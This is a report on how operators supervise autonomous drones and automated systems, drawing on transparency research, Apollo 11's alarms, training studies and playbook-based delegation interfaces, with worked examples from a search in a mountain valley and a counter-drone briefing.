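How much she can infer from silence depends on how reliably the drone reports trouble. Suppose one flight in 20 has departed from the plan by minute 45, and the drone reports nine out of ten such departures. If she has heard nothing, the chance that it is off the plan drops from 5% to about 0.5%. If someone is jamming the radio, she would hear nothing either way, and the chance remains 5%. It also stays close to 5% for faults the drone can't detect, such as a sensor that reports the wrong position.

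People may also mistakenly think they share a model. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind model reconciliation, pointed out to Miller that people generally don't ask for explanations when they believe their reasoning already matches. This saves effort if they are right, but if they are wrong, neither side raises the subject. The Boeing 737 crew who had programmed their own descent saw no reason to ask about the stored cruising altitude until the aircraft stayed level.

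Better access to explanations may even make this worse. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people who merely believed they could look up how an algorithm worked felt they understood it, even if they never read the explanation. This feeling could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. This is consumer psychology research, so it may not apply to trained operators with practical experience of a system. But it is a reason to test what operators have learned from a briefing, since their own confidence may be misleading.

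Groups can also agree on something false. Miller warns that planning and debriefing together can produce groupthink or lead a team to accept risky shortcuts as normal. If a crew has wrongly agreed that a warning is harmless, their shared understanding will lead all of them to ignore it.

Miller argues that a plan makes mismatched models easier to notice. A supervisor who expected the drone to fly to the exit point will be surprised to hear "monitoring" and will ask about it. This works if the two models predict different behaviour and she is watching for it. But if the drone overlooks a hiker and then leaves on schedule, she won't notice the mismatch, because nothing happens that she didn't expect.

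He writes that a distant teammate may still need to confirm that events are following the plan, and that a confirmation may be useful redundancy even when both sides can see the same change. In the eight-vehicle example, 2-second confirmations raise utilisation from 8% to 20%. That extra load seems reasonable if it lets the operator know that a vehicle is still flying, although "on plan" doesn't help if the vehicle's software is mistaken about where it is.

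### Miller's proposed experiment

Researchers could test Miller's predictions with a simple task. In a building with a long corridor and several side rooms, a person asks a robot to fetch a medical kit. There may be several kits, and other people may need them. Researchers could give the person or the robot a false belief, for instance about which room contains a kit or where the person will be waiting. They could then correct some of these beliefs before the task and see how well people understood the robot's behaviour.

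He predicted that:

- Teammates with matching models will need less time, effort and communication to reach the same level of situation awareness.
- Giving information before or after the task will improve awareness and reduce workload, even when people are busy or communication is restricted.
- People who have compared models beforehand will make more accurate inferences in situations that nobody planned for, with little or no explanation at the time.
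- People who have had a debriefing will predict their teammates' behaviour better on later missions, including in unfamiliar situations.

Predictions about unfamiliar situations are the hardest to get right and the most useful to test. An operator who has memorised a schedule can say what the drone should be doing at minute 45, but she has to understand how it makes decisions to predict what it will do when a road closure or a second hiker upsets the schedule.

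Miller had not tested these predictions experimentally when he published them in 2018. His case rested on separate findings that transparency, planning and debriefing are each useful, and a meta-analysis had found that debriefings improve performance. He thought all three probably worked by aligning people's mental models. That is plausible, but planning and debriefing also give people practice, motivation and a chance to settle who does what, so their benefits don't show that moving explanations out of the mission is safe.

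Some studies have tested giving people information beforehand. In the ship experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, participants who read about the aid's reasoning in advance performed better. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that people's trust in an automated car dropped temporarily after the car malfunctioned or asked them to take over, then recovered as they drove without further errors. Transparent information before the drive prevented the drop. People who know a system's limits may not see a takeover request as a sign that something is wrong. But steady trust is only desirable if the car is trustworthy, and the finding doesn't show that these drivers understood the car better during the drive or had less to do.

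### REFLECT and MAD-HATR

Two projects set out to develop the idea for use. One of them, REFLECT (Robust Ecosystem and Framework for LifECycle Transparency), grew directly out of Miller's proposal. Its developers planned to build a set of tools for different stages of a system's use, from design and training to debriefing. The tools would all share one description of tasks and goals based on plays, which are patterns of action agreed in advance. The developers intended REFLECT for planning of all kinds, from quick tactical commands to long-range policy. They promised to demonstrate benefits, but the project description doesn't give an experimental design.

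The other project, MAD-HATR, does have one. *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, which the company SoarTech was developing with funding from the US Air Force. Lyons, who proposed the four models of a robot, co-wrote the paper. MAD-HATR builds on software that helps operators defend a site against small drones by listing possible responses to each drone and ranking them by factors such as threat level and time.

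The software doesn't show operators why a response is unavailable. It can also act on its own under some conditions, which can confuse operators who don't know those conditions. Operators could learn them in training. But the reason a response is unavailable may depend on where the hostile drone is at that moment, so some of that information has to come during the mission.

Barber and colleagues match Lyons's models to the stages of the work. In training, operators learn what the system is for. The briefing covers how it approaches its tasks, the principles behind its decisions and what these mean in the current surroundings. After the mission, operators review what the system did at different points. Barber and colleagues expect operators to need less information during missions as they gain experience.

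To find out which stages matter, they proposed six groups of participants:

| Group | Training | Before the mission | During the mission | After the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | no | no | no |

"Yes" means the group receives transparency information at that stage. Participants would train once and then go through several rounds of briefing, mission and debriefing, so the researchers could see whether the effects grew over time.

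Group 3 is closest to Miller's proposal because its members get the information at every stage except during the mission. If they did as well as group 5, the displays during the mission would add little for people who were well prepared. If they did better, those displays would be hurting group 5's performance.

No group in the design gets transparency only during the mission, which is when most current systems provide it. Miller claims that moving the information out of the mission works better than leaving it there. Comparing group 3 with group 6 would show whether displaced transparency is better than none, but no pair of groups would show whether it is better than transparency provided only during the mission.

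Removing one stage at a time could also hide benefits that overlap. Suppose training and the briefing teach the same rule, and either is enough to learn it. Group 1 would learn it from the briefing and group 2 from training, so both would do as well as group 5. Each stage would look unnecessary, although operators who missed both would not know the rule.

Barber and colleagues also recognise that nobody can remove all the information from a mission. Operators need to know the system's mode, progress and fuel to do the job, so group 3 would still see a basic display. They therefore suggest varying mainly the information about how the system reaches its decisions. This is sensible, but the experiment would then test whether designers can move explanations out of the mission, not whether they can also cut status reports.

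They plan to measure common ground, trust and reliance, but not workload, even though reducing it is the main reason for moving the information. To test the argument properly, they would also need to record how long operators take to deal with events and how often they miss something else, ideally in both calm and overloaded missions. If operators trusted the system appropriately but were just as busy, the results would support only part of Miller's case.

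The 2022 paper contains no results. SoarTech promised to assess the benefits of its approach in simulation during a later phase of the project. No findings from MAD-HATR, REFLECT or Miller's medical-kit experiment appear to have been published by October 2026, though the sponsors may hold unpublished reports.

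## Training operators to know what the system will do

During the first Moon landing, in July 1969, the lunar module's computer displayed an alarm that neither Neil Armstrong nor Buzz Aldrin had seen in training. Within 27 seconds of Armstrong's first report, controllers in Houston told them to continue. The controllers had responded wrongly to a similar alarm in a simulation and had then studied the computer's alarms before the flight, so they could answer quickly.

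### Apollo 11's program alarms

Two other astronauts, Dave Scott and Jim Irwin, were in the simulator when the computer showed alarm 1201. Steve Bales, the controller responsible for guidance, couldn't work out what it meant and aborted the landing unnecessarily. According to Hersch, in *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*, the man running the simulation reprimanded Bales and the flight director, Gene Kranz, and the next day put their team through four more hours of training on alarms alone.

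Kranz also told his staff to write down every computer alarm that could occur, as the engineer Jack Garman recalls in Hack the Moon's *Jack Garman*. Garman, who supported Bales from a back room, made a list and kept it under the Plexiglas on his console. When the astronauts reported a 1202 alarm during the real landing, he knew at once that the computer was only temporarily overloaded, according to NASA's *Apollo Era Hero John "Jack" Garman Dies*.

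*Apollo 11 Program Alarms*, by Adler (1998), who helped write the lunar module's software, explains the codes. The computer had seven small blocks of memory for the jobs it was running and five larger blocks for jobs that needed more space. Alarm 1202 meant that no small block was free for a new job, and 1201 meant that no large block was free. *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004) says the jobs were piling up because of a fault in the connection to a radar, which took about 13% of the computer's time. After each alarm, the computer restarted, resumed important work such as steering the engine, and dropped the unnecessary radar jobs. Engineers at MIT had tested these restarts extensively, so the controllers had good reason to let the landing continue.

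The astronauts heard none of this during the descent. Houston just said, "We're Go on that alarm." When alarm 1201 appeared about four minutes later, Houston answered within about six seconds, "Same type. We're Go." A single rule covered both codes. This helped because the computer raised three of its five alarms within 42 seconds, according to the times in the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969).

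The same flight director and guidance controller had faced the same type of alarm twice and made opposite decisions. Preparation probably explains most of the difference, and Kranz told Good Morning America's *50 Years Later* that he still wonders what they would have done without that preparation. But people also behave differently when a landing is real. Armstrong said astronauts were quick to abort in simulations but wanted to land on the actual flight.

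In NASA's *Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal*, Aldrin says nobody told him what the controllers had learned about the alarms, so he was "very much in the dark". Armstrong would normally have been studying the landing site at that stage, but the alarms kept his attention inside the cockpit until the spacecraft was below 2,000 feet. If the astronauts had known the rule themselves, they could have dismissed the alarms sooner and would have depended less on the radio link, which had dropped out less than a minute before the first alarm.

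### What training can cover

The drone operator in the valley could learn much of what she needs in the same way. *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations*, by Anania, Atkinson and colleagues (2020) of the US Navy, lists skills and knowledge for people who work with unmanned systems. The list includes how the system works, how to apply rules to a class of situations, how to find the cause of a fault and how far to trust the automation. For the search in the valley, a course might include these points:

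| What she learns | Example | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's purpose | It tries to search the whole valley before dark, even if it has to leave doubtful sightings | Dusk is near and drone 2 has a blurred image. Will it stay? |
| Its decision rules | It sends the nearest drone with a suitable sensor | Drone 1 is nearest but has no thermal camera. Which drone will go? |
| Its known limits | Its sensors find life signs less reliably in mountains | Drone 2 has found nothing on the ridge. Would you search there again? |
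| Its typical failures | It mistakes sun-warmed rocks for people | It is late afternoon. Which of these detections would you check first? |
| Its short messages | "Drone 3, wind" means that the wind is above the limit and the drone is turning south | Where will drone 3 be in two minutes? |

She has to predict or decide something to answer the questions, because she could recite every rule in the middle column and still fail to use it in the storm. Anania and colleagues cite earlier research in which pilots had trouble applying in the aircraft what they had learned about automation in the classroom. They also cite advice that operators should practise with a system as well as be told how it works.

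### How teams manage with fewer questions

Much of the case for this training comes from research on human teams. Team members have a shared mental model when they understand the task and one another well enough to predict what the others will do. For example, a navigator who knows that the photographer needs the aircraft's height can send it before the photographer asks.

Entin and Serfaty (1999), in *Adaptive Team Coordination*, trained naval teams to recognise the signs of stress and respond by relying more on anticipating one another's needs, which leaves less to discuss. After the training, the teams performed better than they had before and better than teams without it.

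Researchers often measure this kind of coordination with the anticipation ratio:

anticipation ratio = information transfers ÷ information requests

A high ratio of transfers to requests means that people mostly receive information without asking for it, but not necessarily that they receive fewer messages. Suppose a team makes 60 transfers and 30 requests in an hour, a ratio of 2. Halving the requests to 15 raises the ratio to 4 and reduces the total from 90 messages to 75. Doubling the transfers to 120 instead also raises the ratio to 4, but increases the total to 150. A busy operator would welcome the first change but might not be able to keep up after the second. To assess workload, researchers therefore need to report the number of messages and the time people spend on them as well as the ratio.

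Findings from human teams may not carry over to teams of people and machines. In 2020, Anania and colleagues doubted that the technology of the time allowed people and autonomous systems to share mental models at all. An operator can learn to predict what the drones will do, but a human partner would also learn to predict what the operator will do.

### Training people to work with an artificial pilot

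Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested two kinds of training on 30 teams that flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. Each team had two participants, a navigator and a photographer, who believed that their pilot was a computer program. In fact, someone working for the researchers played the pilot from another room, following a script.

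Every team spent 30 minutes on slides and 40 minutes on a practice mission, then flew five missions of 40 minutes each. From the second mission on, the researchers introduced two kinds of failure. In "automation failures", equipment stopped working. For instance, the photographer's screen lost its flight data, or the photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot. In "autonomy failures", the pilot misunderstood messages, used the wrong speed and height for a target, or flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course.

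Ten teams had only basic training, as a control group. Another ten had coordination training, with slides that showed what information each member had and encouraged members to pass it on. In the practice mission, the pilot set an example by sending or requesting essential information after 20 seconds instead of its usual 60.

The last ten teams had what Johnson and colleagues call calibration training, which aimed to give them realistic expectations of the pilot. Their slides warned that the pilot was still in development, that it made mistakes and that they would have to be persistent with it. During practice, the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher told the participants to resend their message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

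The two kinds of training compared with the control group as follows:

| | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation ratio | higher | no clear difference |
| Score for photographing targets | higher | no clear difference |
| Autonomy failures overcome | more | no improvement |
| Automation failures overcome | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Trust in the pilot after the last mission | no clear difference | higher on a single question, no clear difference on a longer questionnaire |

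Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with broken equipment and calibration training to help with the pilot's mistakes, but neither prediction came true. They suggest that the coordination training had taught a fixed routine, while teams could overcome broken equipment only by finding new routes for information, such as sending the photographer's message through the navigator. The pilot's mistakes were simpler to deal with, so the habit of sending information early may have been enough.

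The failure of calibration training is harder to explain. In two of the three autonomy failures, participants could solve the problem by sending the pilot accurate information until it interpreted it correctly. Their slides had included advice to be persistent, yet they did no better than the control group. The warning may have been too general. Garman's list gave controllers the meaning of each alarm code, whereas these participants knew only that the pilot might fail somehow. They also had no other way to fly the drone, so knowing when to distrust the pilot was of limited use. An operator who can take over the controls might gain more from the same warning.

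The coordination results also call for some caution. Each team faced only three autonomy failures. The target score combined speed with a penalty for missed photographs, and the statistical test on that score appears to have treated hundreds of targets as independent, although they came from only 30 teams. Treating them as independent probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

The experiment offers little evidence about how to reduce messages. The coordination training taught people to send information sooner, not to do without it, and Johnson and colleagues report the anticipation ratio but not the total number of messages. The experiment shows that a short practice session can change how a team communicates for the rest of the day, but not that trained operators need fewer explanations. The participants were also the pilot's teammates rather than its supervisors.

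### Letting operators see the system fail

Training can also let operators see the system fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. During training, some of them saw the software make wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it might. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses looked at more of the available evidence before accepting a diagnosis, though they still did not always check enough. People who accepted a wrong diagnosis during the test tended to be those who checked least.

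Experiencing one kind of failure in training may not prepare operators for another. In *Experience of automation failures in training* (Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell, 2016), some people trained with software that missed faults and others with software that misdiagnosed them. A week later, all of them encountered both kinds of failure. People who had trained with software that missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, perhaps because they had learned to watch for missed faults but not for wrong diagnoses. The groups' trust in the software also differed after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

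Checking takes time, so this training can add to an operator's workload during the mission. Suppose the operator with eight vehicles receives four decisions a minute, and each takes 15 seconds to check. If she checks one in five, she spends 12 seconds of every minute on checks. If seeing failures in training makes her check three in five, she needs 36 seconds, which she may not have.

The operator can do better if the training also teaches her where the failures occur. Suppose 80% of the software's mistakes happen over ridges, and ridges account for 20% of its decisions. If she checks only those decisions, she still spends 12 seconds a minute but has a chance to catch 80% of the mistakes. If she checked the same number at random, she could catch only 20%. However, she will miss every mistake over flat ground, so the advice depends on reliable failure records, and a new system has hardly any.

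### Showing what a learned policy does

Trainers can explain a rule like "send the nearest drone with a suitable sensor" in a sentence. Some systems instead use trial and error to learn a policy, which determines the action they take in each situation. Even the engineers who built such a system may be unable to summarise its policy as a few rules. Operators could watch it work for hours, but most of what they saw would be routine.

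Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed a way to choose short clips of the system's behaviour for people to watch. Many learning systems estimate how well things will turn out after each possible action. HIGHLIGHTS uses these estimates to find the situations where the choice matters most:

importance = estimated value of the best action − estimated value of the worst action

Over flat forest, a drone might estimate the value of turning left at 62 and of turning right at 58, so the importance is 4. At a windy ridge, it might estimate the value of turning back at 90 and of flying on at 10, so the importance is 80. The operator would see a clip of the ridge. A second version of the method also avoids clips that are too similar, such as several of drones turning back at ridges.

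The researchers tested the method with software that plays Pac-Man. People judged the abilities of different software players more accurately from clips that HIGHLIGHTS chose than from clips chosen in simpler ways. This is encouraging, but the experiment didn't test whether people could predict what a system would do next while busy with other things, as a drone operator must.

The method also relies on the system's own estimates. If a drone's software can't tell a hiker in a grey jacket from a boulder, it will estimate that flying past does no harm and give that moment an importance close to zero. The clips will then leave out the mistake the operator most needs to know about. Trainers would have to add such cases from accident reports and tests, so HIGHLIGHTS and failure exposure seem to work better together than either would alone.

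### Forgetting

In 1991, Armstrong and Aldrin reviewed the landing transcript with the editor of the NASA journal, and Armstrong said they would need another half day in the simulator to remember some of it. An operator who last practised a procedure six months ago has had less time to forget it, but she may need to recall it within seconds.

Forgetting matters most for short messages because they depend on what the operator remembers. Suppose a full message takes her 9 seconds to deal with. A two-word version takes 3 seconds if she remembers what it means, but if she has forgotten, she needs another 30 seconds to find out. If she remembers a share *m* of the messages, the short version takes an average of

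3*m* + 33(1 − *m*) = 33 − 30*m* seconds

The short messages take less than 9 seconds each on average only if *m* is above 0.8. If the operator remembers 90% of them, they take an average of 6 seconds each, a third less than full sentences. If she remembers 70%, they take 12 seconds, which is longer than full sentences would take.

An operator will remember common messages because she sees them every day, but she will forget the rare ones, which may well be the most urgent. Designers should therefore shorten the common messages and write out the rare ones. A good reference list also helps. If she can find any code in 5 seconds, a forgotten short message takes 8 seconds in total, which is still faster than reading the full version. Garman knew what 1202 meant without looking it up, but he also had the list in front of him.

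### Cases that nobody rehearsed

The Apollo controllers were lucky that the simulation included the right type of alarm. The summary of Garman's *Invited Mishap and Lessons Learned Talk* (NASA Office of Logic Design) describes the work as preparing for failures that "just can't happen". The computer's designers had not expected it to run out of time, so there was little obvious reason to practise for that.

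Trainers can't cover every case by adding more simulations. A system with 10 possible faults has 45 pairs of faults and 120 sets of three. A crew practising one case an hour would need 175 hours to go through all the single faults, pairs and sets of three once. Few crews have that much time, and Qantas Flight 32 had far more than three faults. Crews can prepare for more cases if they learn rules for types of failure, as the controllers did when they treated the 1201 and 1202 alarms alike, but they then need to be sure that a new alarm belongs to a familiar type.

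Simulations can also leave out partial failures. Aldrin told NASA that in training, equipment had either worked or failed. He could not recall practising with an intermittent radio link like the one during the landing, and he found it distracting not to know whether Houston could still help. A drone operator who has practised only with perfect communications or none may be just as unprepared for a link that loses every third message.

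### When an update makes the training wrong

Operators who have learned a system correctly can make mistakes when its software changes. On Apollo 11, each nudge of the hand controller moved the computer's landing target half a degree forwards or backwards, or two degrees to the side. For Apollo 15 and later flights, engineers changed both steps to one degree. A pilot who flew the new version with the old habits would have moved the target twice as far forwards as he intended, and half as far sideways. The astronauts trained for months before each flight, but a drone operator may find that her software has changed overnight.

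Anania and colleagues expect that operators will need continuing training as systems take on more tasks. They also cite a finding by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, that developers often build unmanned systems before anyone fully understands how people will use them. The first training course for such a system may therefore be partly guesswork, and trainers will have to revise it even if the software doesn't change.

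Retraining can be short if it covers only the changes that affect what operators will see. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *"I Don't Think So"*, developed a method that could help find these changes. It compares two policies and makes clips of situations in which they would choose different actions. In their experiments, people compared two systems more successfully with these clips than with separate HIGHLIGHTS clips of each. Amitai and Amir did not test the method on operators learning about an update, but similar clips could show an operator how the old and new versions of her software handle the same ridge.

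Until an operator has retrained after an update, the short messages she learned may mislead her. If the update makes drones climb above the wind instead of turning south, the message "drone 3, wind" will make her look for drone 3 in the wrong place. Designers can prevent this by giving the new behaviour a new message, or by restoring the full explanation until every operator has retrained.

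## Agreeing the plan before the mission

The operator in the valley can learn in training that her software sends the nearest drone with a suitable sensor, but she needs a briefing to learn where the hikers left their car, which slopes walkers have already searched, and when the wind will rise this afternoon. In the briefing she also settles the mission's goal, which tasks come first, what the drones must avoid, what they will do if the wind rises early, and how late a drone may run before the software alerts her.

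*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* describes a similar arrangement for pilots who direct several unmanned aircraft. Planning software gathers information and proposes a plan for every aircraft. The pilots set the objectives and priorities, follow progress and make the decisions that need human judgement.

### Five kinds of instruction

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, lists five ways to instruct an automated subordinate. Each one gives the subordinate a different duty, as these examples from the valley illustrate:

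| Instruction | Example | The system's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find the hikers | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| Plan | Search the north ridge, then the river path, then land | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Constraint | Don't fly over the campsite | Avoid this, or report that it can't |
| Stipulation | Use drone 2 for the river path | Include this, or report that it can't |
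| Policy | Watching a possible hiker matters more than finishing the area before dark | Choose whatever scores best under these priorities |

A plan can include branches, such as "if the wind on the ridge passes the limit, search the southern slope instead". A policy covers situations that nobody can list in advance. Miller describes it as a set of rules that each add or subtract value. Suppose the rules for the valley give 30 points for keeping a possible hiker in view and 20 for finishing the search area before dark, and subtract 100 for landing on reserve fuel. One drone breaks down, and the remaining drone can either hover over a doubtful sighting or finish the area. It will hover, because 30 is more than 20. If hovering would mean landing on reserve fuel, it scores −70, so the drone will finish the area instead. The team never discussed a breakdown, but an operator who knows the points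 can predict both decisions.

### What a play contains

Nobody has time to write out all these instructions during a mission, so Miller borrowed the idea of a playbook from sports teams. A play is a named goal with a partly fixed method for reaching it. He and Raja Parasuraman described the approach in 2007 in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*. They argued that the supervisor and the automation need a shared model that divides large tasks into smaller ones, so that the supervisor can choose the level at which to delegate.

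Miller's prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft includes a play called "Airfield Denial". It always has phases for flying in, attacking and flying out, and it may include a strike on air defences. The operator selects the play and marks a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map. She can then press "Finish Plan" to have the software complete the plan. In extreme cases, five selections were enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

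She can also open the play and adjust it, for example by choosing particular aircraft or having them fly in separately. The software reports any choices that are not feasible, such as a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range. Adjusting a play takes longer than calling it, but Miller (2014) points out in *Trust and Delegation* that a supervisor who reviews or negotiates a plan better understands what the subordinate will do.

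A play's name shortens every later message about it. Suppose the valley team has a play called "ridge sweep", in which a drone flies four passes along the ridge at 80 metres, starting at the north end, and then lands by the road. If the operator hears "drone 2, pass 3", she knows that the drone is flying south at 80 metres, that more than half of the sweep is done and that the drone will land by the road. But if a colleague has changed the sweep to six passes without telling her, she will wrongly think it is more than half done. The team should give a changed play a new name, or the drone should report "pass 3 of 6".

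Plays also depend on unstated assumptions, the shared rules and priorities that Miller calls a "backplane". Many drones already have some of these rules built in, such as returning to a set point if they lose the control signal. If the ridge blocks the radio, drone 2 may turn for home in the middle of its sweep, as its designers intended. Miller recommends that software flag such conflicts before a play starts, for instance when the play would take a drone down to its minimum fuel. A briefing can then cover the few built-in behaviours that today's plan is likely to trigger.

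### Experiments with plays

Plays can save a lot of time when they match the task. Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, tested six pairs of young men who played video games regularly but had never flown drones. Each participant had three or five simulated drones and could transfer them to his partner. His tasks, in order of priority, were to attack high-value targets, track military vehicles, mark civilian vehicles and answer chat messages. In some sessions he controlled the drones manually, and in others he could call plays to watch a place, patrol a route or prepare an attack.

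| | Manual control | Plays |
|---|---|---|
| Time to attack a target in the city | 65 s | 33 s |
| High-value targets attacked correctly | 56% | 60% (no reliable difference) |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 55% |
| Time to answer a chat message | 28 s | 24 s |
| Overall score | 62% | 66% (no reliable difference) |

Participants rated their workload near the middle of the scale in both conditions. Plays did not speed up attacks along a road, where targets were easier to pick out. The lower response rate to chat messages amounts to little more than half a message per session, but Fern and colleagues suspect plays may have narrowed participants' attention. They also tested general aids for managing the drones' cameras. Participants using these aids attacked only 32% of targets correctly. The researchers warn that a small set of plays may help little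 where tasks change often.

The US Air Force built plays into IMPACT, a prototype control station that lets one person manage a dozen simulated vehicles (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017, *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*). The vehicles defend a military base by air, land and sea. In an example from *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface for Unmanned Vehicle* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022), an operator calls a play to watch a building from the air. One program recommends a vehicle based on factors such as travel time and fuel, and another plans a route around no-fly zones. A third monitors the play and alerts the operator if the vehicle won't arrive on time.

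In one Air Force test, eight people with military experience ran 12 vehicles for two hour-long missions with IMPACT and two with a control station that had no plays. With IMPACT, they did better on several measures and needed fewer mouse clicks. IMPACT also had other aids, so the plays may not account for all of the difference. The participants called 388 plays, or about one every two and a half minutes each. They had trained for a full day, but they still gave most of their orders during the mission.

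The operators could have called plays by name through a microphone, but did so only three times. The speech software got almost a quarter of the words wrong, even when people used the permitted phrases. The two operators who tried it did not confirm their spoken orders straight away, and these calls took an average of 14 minutes to complete. Calling a play by a short name saves time only if the software recognises the name and the operator can see that it has.

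Evidence from larger groups of robots is mixed. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* (2005), people used plays, manual control or both to direct up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) considered that study only a partial validation because the game was fairly simple. They warned that delegation might leave operators with uneven workloads and long delays when they switched tasks.

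DARPA, the US military's research agency, later held field exercises in which one commander directed a large swarm of mixed robots. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams, one of the researchers, who compares the commander to a quarterback selecting a play and making small changes to it. She concludes that one trained person can deploy such a swarm. But *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) reports that the commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold.

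These experiments mainly concern how people give orders. Fern and colleagues measured speed, accuracy and workload, but not whether participants knew what their drones would do next or had fewer questions about the drones. Their results support plays as a quick way to delegate, but are weaker evidence that agreeing on a plan can replace explanations.

*Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright, 2020) describes a US Army project on tools for crews who command robotic combat vehicles. The tools include a route planner that shows its reasoning and a display for comparing options. The project aimed to improve crews' understanding of the vehicles' actions, intentions and reasoning by at least 25% over the existing interface. The paper gives no results.

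### A briefing for a counter-drone team

Barber and colleagues are extending counter-drone software that uses defence zones on a map to help determine which responses it may offer. The rules of engagement authorise or prohibit each response.

The following briefing uses these elements, but its zones, rules and numbers are invented. The team is defending a base with a fuel store, and hostile drones fly at about 15 metres per second.

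| Zone | Authorised actions | Rule | When the system may act alone | What it must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the fence | Track and photograph | No interference with aircraft outside the base | Always, for tracking and photographs | A drone that will cross the fence within 60 seconds |
| Inside the fence | Also jam the drone's radio | Jamming only if no friendly aircraft is within 1 km | Never, for jamming | Jamming has failed or become unavailable |
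| Within 300 metres of the fuel store | Also launch an interceptor with a net | Capture allowed to protect the fuel | If the drone hasn't identified itself as friendly and will reach the store within 20 seconds | Every launch and its result |

Each part of the briefing removes a question that the operator might otherwise ask during the mission, though some facts still have to reach her at the time:

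| What she learns beforehand | Question it removes | What she still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The actions for each zone | Why can't I jam this drone? | Which zone the drone is in |
| The rule behind each action | Why did the jamming option disappear? | A friendly aircraft has come within 1 km |
| When the system may act alone | Why did it launch without asking me? | It has launched, and whether it caught the drone |
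| What it must report | Would I have heard if the jamming had failed? | The system and its link are still working |

Suppose a drone is 900 metres outside the fence and heading for the fuel store. The system displays "fence, 60 seconds", so the operator knows that she will soon be able to jam it. Barber and colleagues propose showing such future permissions on the display, based on the drone's predicted path. Just after the drone crosses the fence, the jamming option disappears and the word "friendly" appears next to it. She can start looking for the friendly aircraft without having to read a sentence about the rule.

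When the drone comes within 300 metres of the store, the operator sees "net launched". From the briefing, she can infer that the drone had not identified itself as friendly and was less than 20 seconds away. She can't infer that it was hostile, because a friendly drone with a broken transmitter would have looked the same. A good briefing would include this caveat.

The 20-second rule exists because a request for approval could easily come too late. A busy operator can miss even a 30-second deadline for a veto, and even if she answered the request first, she might not have time to look at the drone properly. So the team must decide at the briefing, before anyone has seen the drone, whether the system may launch. If the rule is wrong, even a fast operator probably won't be able to correct it during the mission.

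Barber and colleagues note that a standard five-part military order would be mostly text, while a visual briefing could include maps and symbols. If the team marks the zones on the map the operator will use during the mission, she won't have to translate a written description into positions on her screen.

### How far the system may depart from the plan

Drones don't follow a plan's timing exactly, so the team also has to agree on how large a departure is worth reporting. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller gives the example of an anaesthetist who supervises several colleagues. She reviews their plans at the start and hears from them periodically, but they interrupt her other work if a patient's condition departs significantly from the plan.

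A sensible limit depends on how much time the operator needs to respond to a problem. Suppose drone 3 is due at the ridge at 14:45, and the light will be too poor after 15:00. If it doesn't arrive, the operator needs four minutes to choose a replacement, and the replacement needs six minutes to fly there. She must hear about the problem by 14:50, so the limit is five minutes.

A narrower limit would give her more time but also more messages. If arrival times are normally distributed around the plan with a standard deviation of four minutes, a five-minute limit would produce reports on about 11% of flights. A two-minute limit would produce reports on about 31%, mostly about delays that don't matter.

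The system can also report a delay earlier by forecasting it. Suppose drone 3 takes off at 13:45 and is due at 14:45, but a headwind slows it by a quarter, so that it will arrive at 15:05. If the system checks only whether the drone has arrived, it alerts the operator at 14:50. If it compares the drone's position with the schedule, it alerts her at 14:05, when the drone is five minutes behind. If it forecasts the arrival time, as IMPACT's monitoring does, it could alert her within a few minutes of take-off. But if the wind then drops, she will have planned a replacement unnecessarily. The team could agree that the system should report a forecast delay only after the forecast has persisted for five minutes.

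### When the plan no longer fits

A team can't plan for everything in a half-hour briefing, so it should start with events that leave no time to think, such as a drone that can reach the fuel store in 20 seconds. The operator can usually deal with a slow battery leak or a late arrival when it happens. Leaving such problems out also keeps the briefing short enough to remember.

Some events will still surprise everyone. Perelman and colleagues allowed for this in their simulation, where crews plan on a map made beforehand that may omit craters, rubble or parked vehicles. Cummings, How and colleagues observe in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that automated planners find routes and assign vehicles faster than people can, but can be brittle when something unexpected happens. A policy helps only if its rules still reflect what people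 want. If the temperature in the valley drops sharply, finding the hikers before dark may become far more urgent, but the software will keep using this morning's points until the operator changes them.

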